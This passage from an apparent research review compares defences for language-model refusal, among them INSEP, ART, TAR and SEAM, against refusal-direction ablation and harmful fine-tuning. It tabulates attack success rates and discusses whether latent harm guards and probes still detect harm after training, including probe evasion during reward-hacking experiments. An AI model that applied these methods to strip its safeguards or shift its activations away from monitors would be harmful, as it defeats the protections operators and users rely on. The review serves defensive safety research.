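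No outside group appears to have tested INSEP yet. The comparison also leaves out DeepRefusal, extended refusals, DDO and the progressive method of Coalson and Hong. Muhamed and colleagues didn't include INSEP. The most informative next experiment would test INSEP, DDO and RepBend on the same models against repeated re-estimation, a search over token positions and an optimised direction, and measure answer quality after each attack.

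## Judging resistance to fine-tuning

Ablation works only if the attacker can find the right direction to remove, but fine-tuning doesn't require finding one. Each training step adjusts many weights at once to make harmful answers more likely, which weakens refusal even if it depends on several directions or on one that nobody could estimate.

Suppose a model refuses when either of two entries in its activation is above 3, and a harmful request has the activation (5, 5). Ablating the first entry leaves (0, 5), so the model still refuses. Fine-tuning can change a later layer to raise the threshold for both entries from 3 to 10. The model then answers the request, although its activation is still (5, 5).

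In this example, the model has stopped refusing but both of its signals are intact. A test of resistance to fine-tuning therefore has to measure refusal and the harmfulness signal separately. Refusal matters most for an open release, where it may be the only safeguard left, while the harmfulness signal matters to a host that runs a latent guard.

### Refusal after 100 steps

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their shared comparison of defences against ablation, but they ran one check on Llama-3.2-1B. They trained the undefended model and seven defended versions on harmful data for 100 steps, and scored harm from 0 to 1. The last column gives each model's highest harm score under any of their ablation attacks.

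| Defence | Harm after fine-tuning | Harm after the worst ablation attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |

After fine-tuning, every defended model was within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four of the seven were more harmful than it. Brugere and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their main comparison partly because it didn't separate the defences. That is a fair reason when ranking defences, but for a developer deciding whether to release a model, the important result is that the defences made little difference after fine-tuning.

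LAT shows the sharpest contrast. On this base model, it refused most harmless prompts even before an attack, and after ablation it refused everything. Yet after 100 steps of fine-tuning, it had the highest harm score. The difference from the undefended model is small and may be due to chance, but LAT's extreme tendency to refuse clearly gave no protection. Retraining also undid much of what LAT had achieved in Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning tests.

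Booster's result is also discouraging, because it was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. However, this was one attack of fixed length on a model with 1 billion parameters. When every model fails, the test can't show whether some lasted longer than others. Measuring harm after 10, 30 and 100 steps would show whether a defence at least slows the attack.

### TAR and SEAM

Kuo and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, which included ART and two defences designed against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM.

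TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates fine-tuning during training, much as ART simulates ablation. In each round, TAR puts a copy of the model through several steps of harmful fine-tuning. It then measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and changes the model's own weights so that a future attacked copy will prefer refusals. A separate loss keeps the model's ordinary answers, and the activations behind them, close to those of the original model.

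SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposing directions. For example, if a model has two weights, the gradient might be (−0.8, 0.6) for harmful answers and (1, 0) for ordinary ones. An attacker who makes harmful answers more likely moves the weights along (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this movement and the ordinary gradient is positive (0.8), so the loss on ordinary answers rises. If the attacker keeps training, the model should become bad at everything.

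Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned each defended model on 1,000 examples, of which a tenth were harmful and the rest came from a sentiment-classification task. The table gives the attack success rates on BeaverTails alongside the ablation results for the same models.

| Training | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| SEAM, then ART | 73.6% | 78% |
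| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| TAR, then ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, although it was the best defence against ablation. TAR was the best single defence against fine-tuning, but the attack succeeded on half of the requests. Against the three other defences tested (RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster), it succeeded on between 56.8% and 75.8% of requests. Adding ART to TAR lowered the attack's success rate by seven percentage points, but adding it to SEAM had no effect, so it is unclear whether ART would help in other combinations.

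SEAM is meant to leave the attacker with a damaged model, but attack success rate doesn't measure that damage. A fairer test would also measure how well the fine-tuned model performs ordinary tasks.

The attack was also mild compared with what an openly released model could face. It used mostly ordinary data, much like what a customer might upload to a hosted service, whereas someone who holds the weights can train on harmful examples alone for as long as they like. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, points to a wide gap between published claims and outside tests. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but other researchers' red-teaming has found that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

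Removing knowledge has withstood fine-tuning for longer than protecting refusal has. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's original training data. The resulting models, which had to learn the subject from scratch, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of such text, but none resisted an attacker who combined fine-tuning with relevant documents in the prompt.

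### Ablation against defences built for fine-tuning

In their main experiment, Kuo and colleagues ran the converse test by ablating models trained with TAR or SEAM to resist fine-tuning. With Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails, ablation succeeded on 85% of requests against the base model, 73% against SEAM and 26% against TAR. Without an attack, the rates were 13%, 2% and 5%, respectively.

SEAM fails because its protection is in the gradients, and an attacker who projects out a direction never takes a gradient step. There are several reasons to doubt that TAR's 26% reflects real resistance, though it looks more like it than SEAM's result does.

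The first is the judge, which for these figures was a 13-billion-parameter model released with HarmBench. In the earlier table, where a different model judged the answers, ablation succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests. The base model and SEAM also scored higher there, but by much less.

The published figures for other benchmarks are also inconsistent. Kuo and colleagues' main results give TAR an ablation success rate of 33% on HarmBench, but a later table gives 77% for what is described as the same full search. The two figures for AdvBench are 62% and 68%. Only the BeaverTails figure is the same in both places.

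TAR also damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4 before any attack, on a test where guessing gives about 25. SEAM lowered the score only to 63.0. Kuo and colleagues also scored each model's answers to everyday instructions with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. Ablation lowered TAR's score from 28.9 to 21.6, while the scores of the base model and SEAM rose slightly. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from poor answers that the judge didn't count as harmful.

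Kuo and colleagues suggest another explanation. They argue that a model can refuse only if it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and in plots of the activations after ablation, TAR kept the two groups further apart than SEAM or the base model did. INSEP fits this explanation because its models still distinguish the two groups, even though the attacker's estimated direction no longer does. However, the plots cover only three models, and a less capable model could produce a different pattern for unrelated reasons.

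Resistance to ablation doesn't imply resistance to fine-tuning, or vice versa. INSEP and ART withstood ablation on Llama-3.2-1B far better than the undefended model, but 100 steps of fine-tuning removed that advantage. SEAM, designed to resist fine-tuning, hardly slowed ablation. An attacker will choose whichever attack works, so a developer has to test the model against both after all training is finished.

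### Whether the harmfulness signal survives

Fine-tuning may damage a latent guard less than it damages refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. To create the training data, they steered the models away from refusing harmful requests and recorded the models' answers. They then trained the models to give these answers without steering.

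The models began to comply with harmful requests that weren't in the training data. But the harmfulness score of those requests, read at the last token of the instruction, barely changed, even with more training examples. Since the guard classifies requests by this score, it would still have flagged them. We would expect this if the training changed how the later layers used the signal, as in the example with the two thresholds.

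Zhao and colleagues call the attack "narrow", and the result may not hold for broader fine-tuning. The models were trained on their own answers, so their weights probably had to change very little. Answers from another source could require larger changes. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on a few hundred examples, which is a small dataset for a customer who pays for fine-tuning. The loss also covered only the words of the answer, so nothing in the training rewarded a change in the harmfulness signal.

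The published scores also cover only harmful requests. A guard relies on the difference between these scores and those of harmless requests, so it could fail if fine-tuning raised the harmless scores, even if the harmful ones stayed the same. It would then catch as many attacks as before but flag many more ordinary messages.

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal persisted in much the same way. After fine-tuning, they computed a new direction at the last template token by comparing harmless requests with harmful ones that the model answered only because of the training. Adding this direction to harmless requests still caused many refusals, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples.

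If both signals survived fine-tuning, the harmfulness signal may not be especially durable. The fine-tuning may have been too light to disturb either one. The refusal result also shows that a signal can remain in a model that no longer acts on it. A stable harmfulness score is therefore useful to a guard, but it is no reason to expect the model to refuse.

### Training that changes the signal

Training that targets the signal directly is a harder test. INSEP's own training does this by pulling harmful and harmless prompts together along their difference in means. Brugere and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.2-1B this way for six times the usual number of steps, and the average AUROC of a refitted linear classifier remained at 0.996. However, the distance between the two groups, measured in standard deviations and allowing for the spread in every direction, fell from 18.6 to 2.7.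 AUROC barely reflects this loss, which could still affect a guard that needs a very low false-alarm rate.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of training methods, including reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. They used probes as part of the training signal and found that, in most settings, refitted linear probes could still detect the unwanted behaviour.

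The original probe's reliability depended on how training used its score. When the score served only as a reward, training made low-scoring answers more likely, and the probe remained largely reliable. In the other version, training also adjusted the weights to lower an answer's score without changing its words, which encourages the model to shift its activations away from the patterns the probe detects. This badly degraded the original probe in experiments on reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task, but refitting the probe restored detection.

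Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to another direction, where a refitted linear probe will find it. It can disappear from the layer, or it can remain in a form that no linear probe detects. For example, suppose harmless requests all have a value of 0 along some direction, while half of the harmful ones have 3 and the other half have −3. Both groups average 0, so the difference in means is 0, but the squared values are 0 and 9, so a guard that uses the square would separate the groups perfectly. A host whose linear guard fails after fine-tuning should try a non-linear one before concluding that the signal has gone.

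A repeat of the harmfulness experiment from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used reinforcement learning, with the reward taken from a harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of the original model. At the same level of general ability, the trained model was less harmful than models trained against continuously updated probes, and its harmfulness signal was easier to monitor after training.

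These results are encouraging for guards, but they come from training that aimed to make models safer. Reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers could affect the signal differently. The most useful next test would be to train larger models on thousands of varied harmful examples, or reward them for harmful compliance, and then measure a guard's detection and false-alarm rates with and without refitting it.

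### What a fine-tuning host gains

A surviving harmfulness signal benefits a host that offers fine-tuning and keeps the guard running on the tuned model. A customer who only uploads data can't switch off the guard or train directly against its score, so the worst case in Fel and colleagues' experiments doesn't arise. The customer might still choose data that shifts the signal indirectly, which Zhao and colleagues' test doesn't rule out.

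How much the host gains from a latent guard also depends on how well text classifiers detect harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 ways of reading harm from activations across 15 chat models. It confirmed that the signal at the end of the instruction is largely independent of whether the model refuses, which is what a host needs once fine-tuning has removed refusal. But the signal became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. On every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) ranked prompts by harm better than the original latent guard. Trained probes also did better than that guard, but only about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples.

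This weakens the case for relying on a latent guard after fine-tuning. A customer's fine-tuning can't degrade a separate text classifier, because it doesn't change the classifier. A host can protect a latent guard in the same way by running it on a frozen copy of the original model, which keeps the guard's reference prompts and threshold valid for every customer. However, this requires an extra pass over each request, which removes much of the guard's computational advantage.

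The host can also use such a copy during fine-tuning. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a probe reads the activations of a frozen reference model and predicts whether each training example is harmful. The prediction adjusts the balance between learning from the example and staying close to the reference model. The probes had an AUROC above 0.9. That would be too weak for blocking requests on its own, but mistakes do less harm here because a harmless example with a high risk score still influences the tuned model, only less.

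A host that prefers to read the tuned model directly should test the guard after every fine-tuning job. It can run a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts through the model, including harmless ones on the customer's subject, and compare the detection and false-alarm rates with those from before the job. If either rate has worsened, the host can recompute the harmful and harmless centres using only the original 200 reference prompts, then repeat the test before serving the model.
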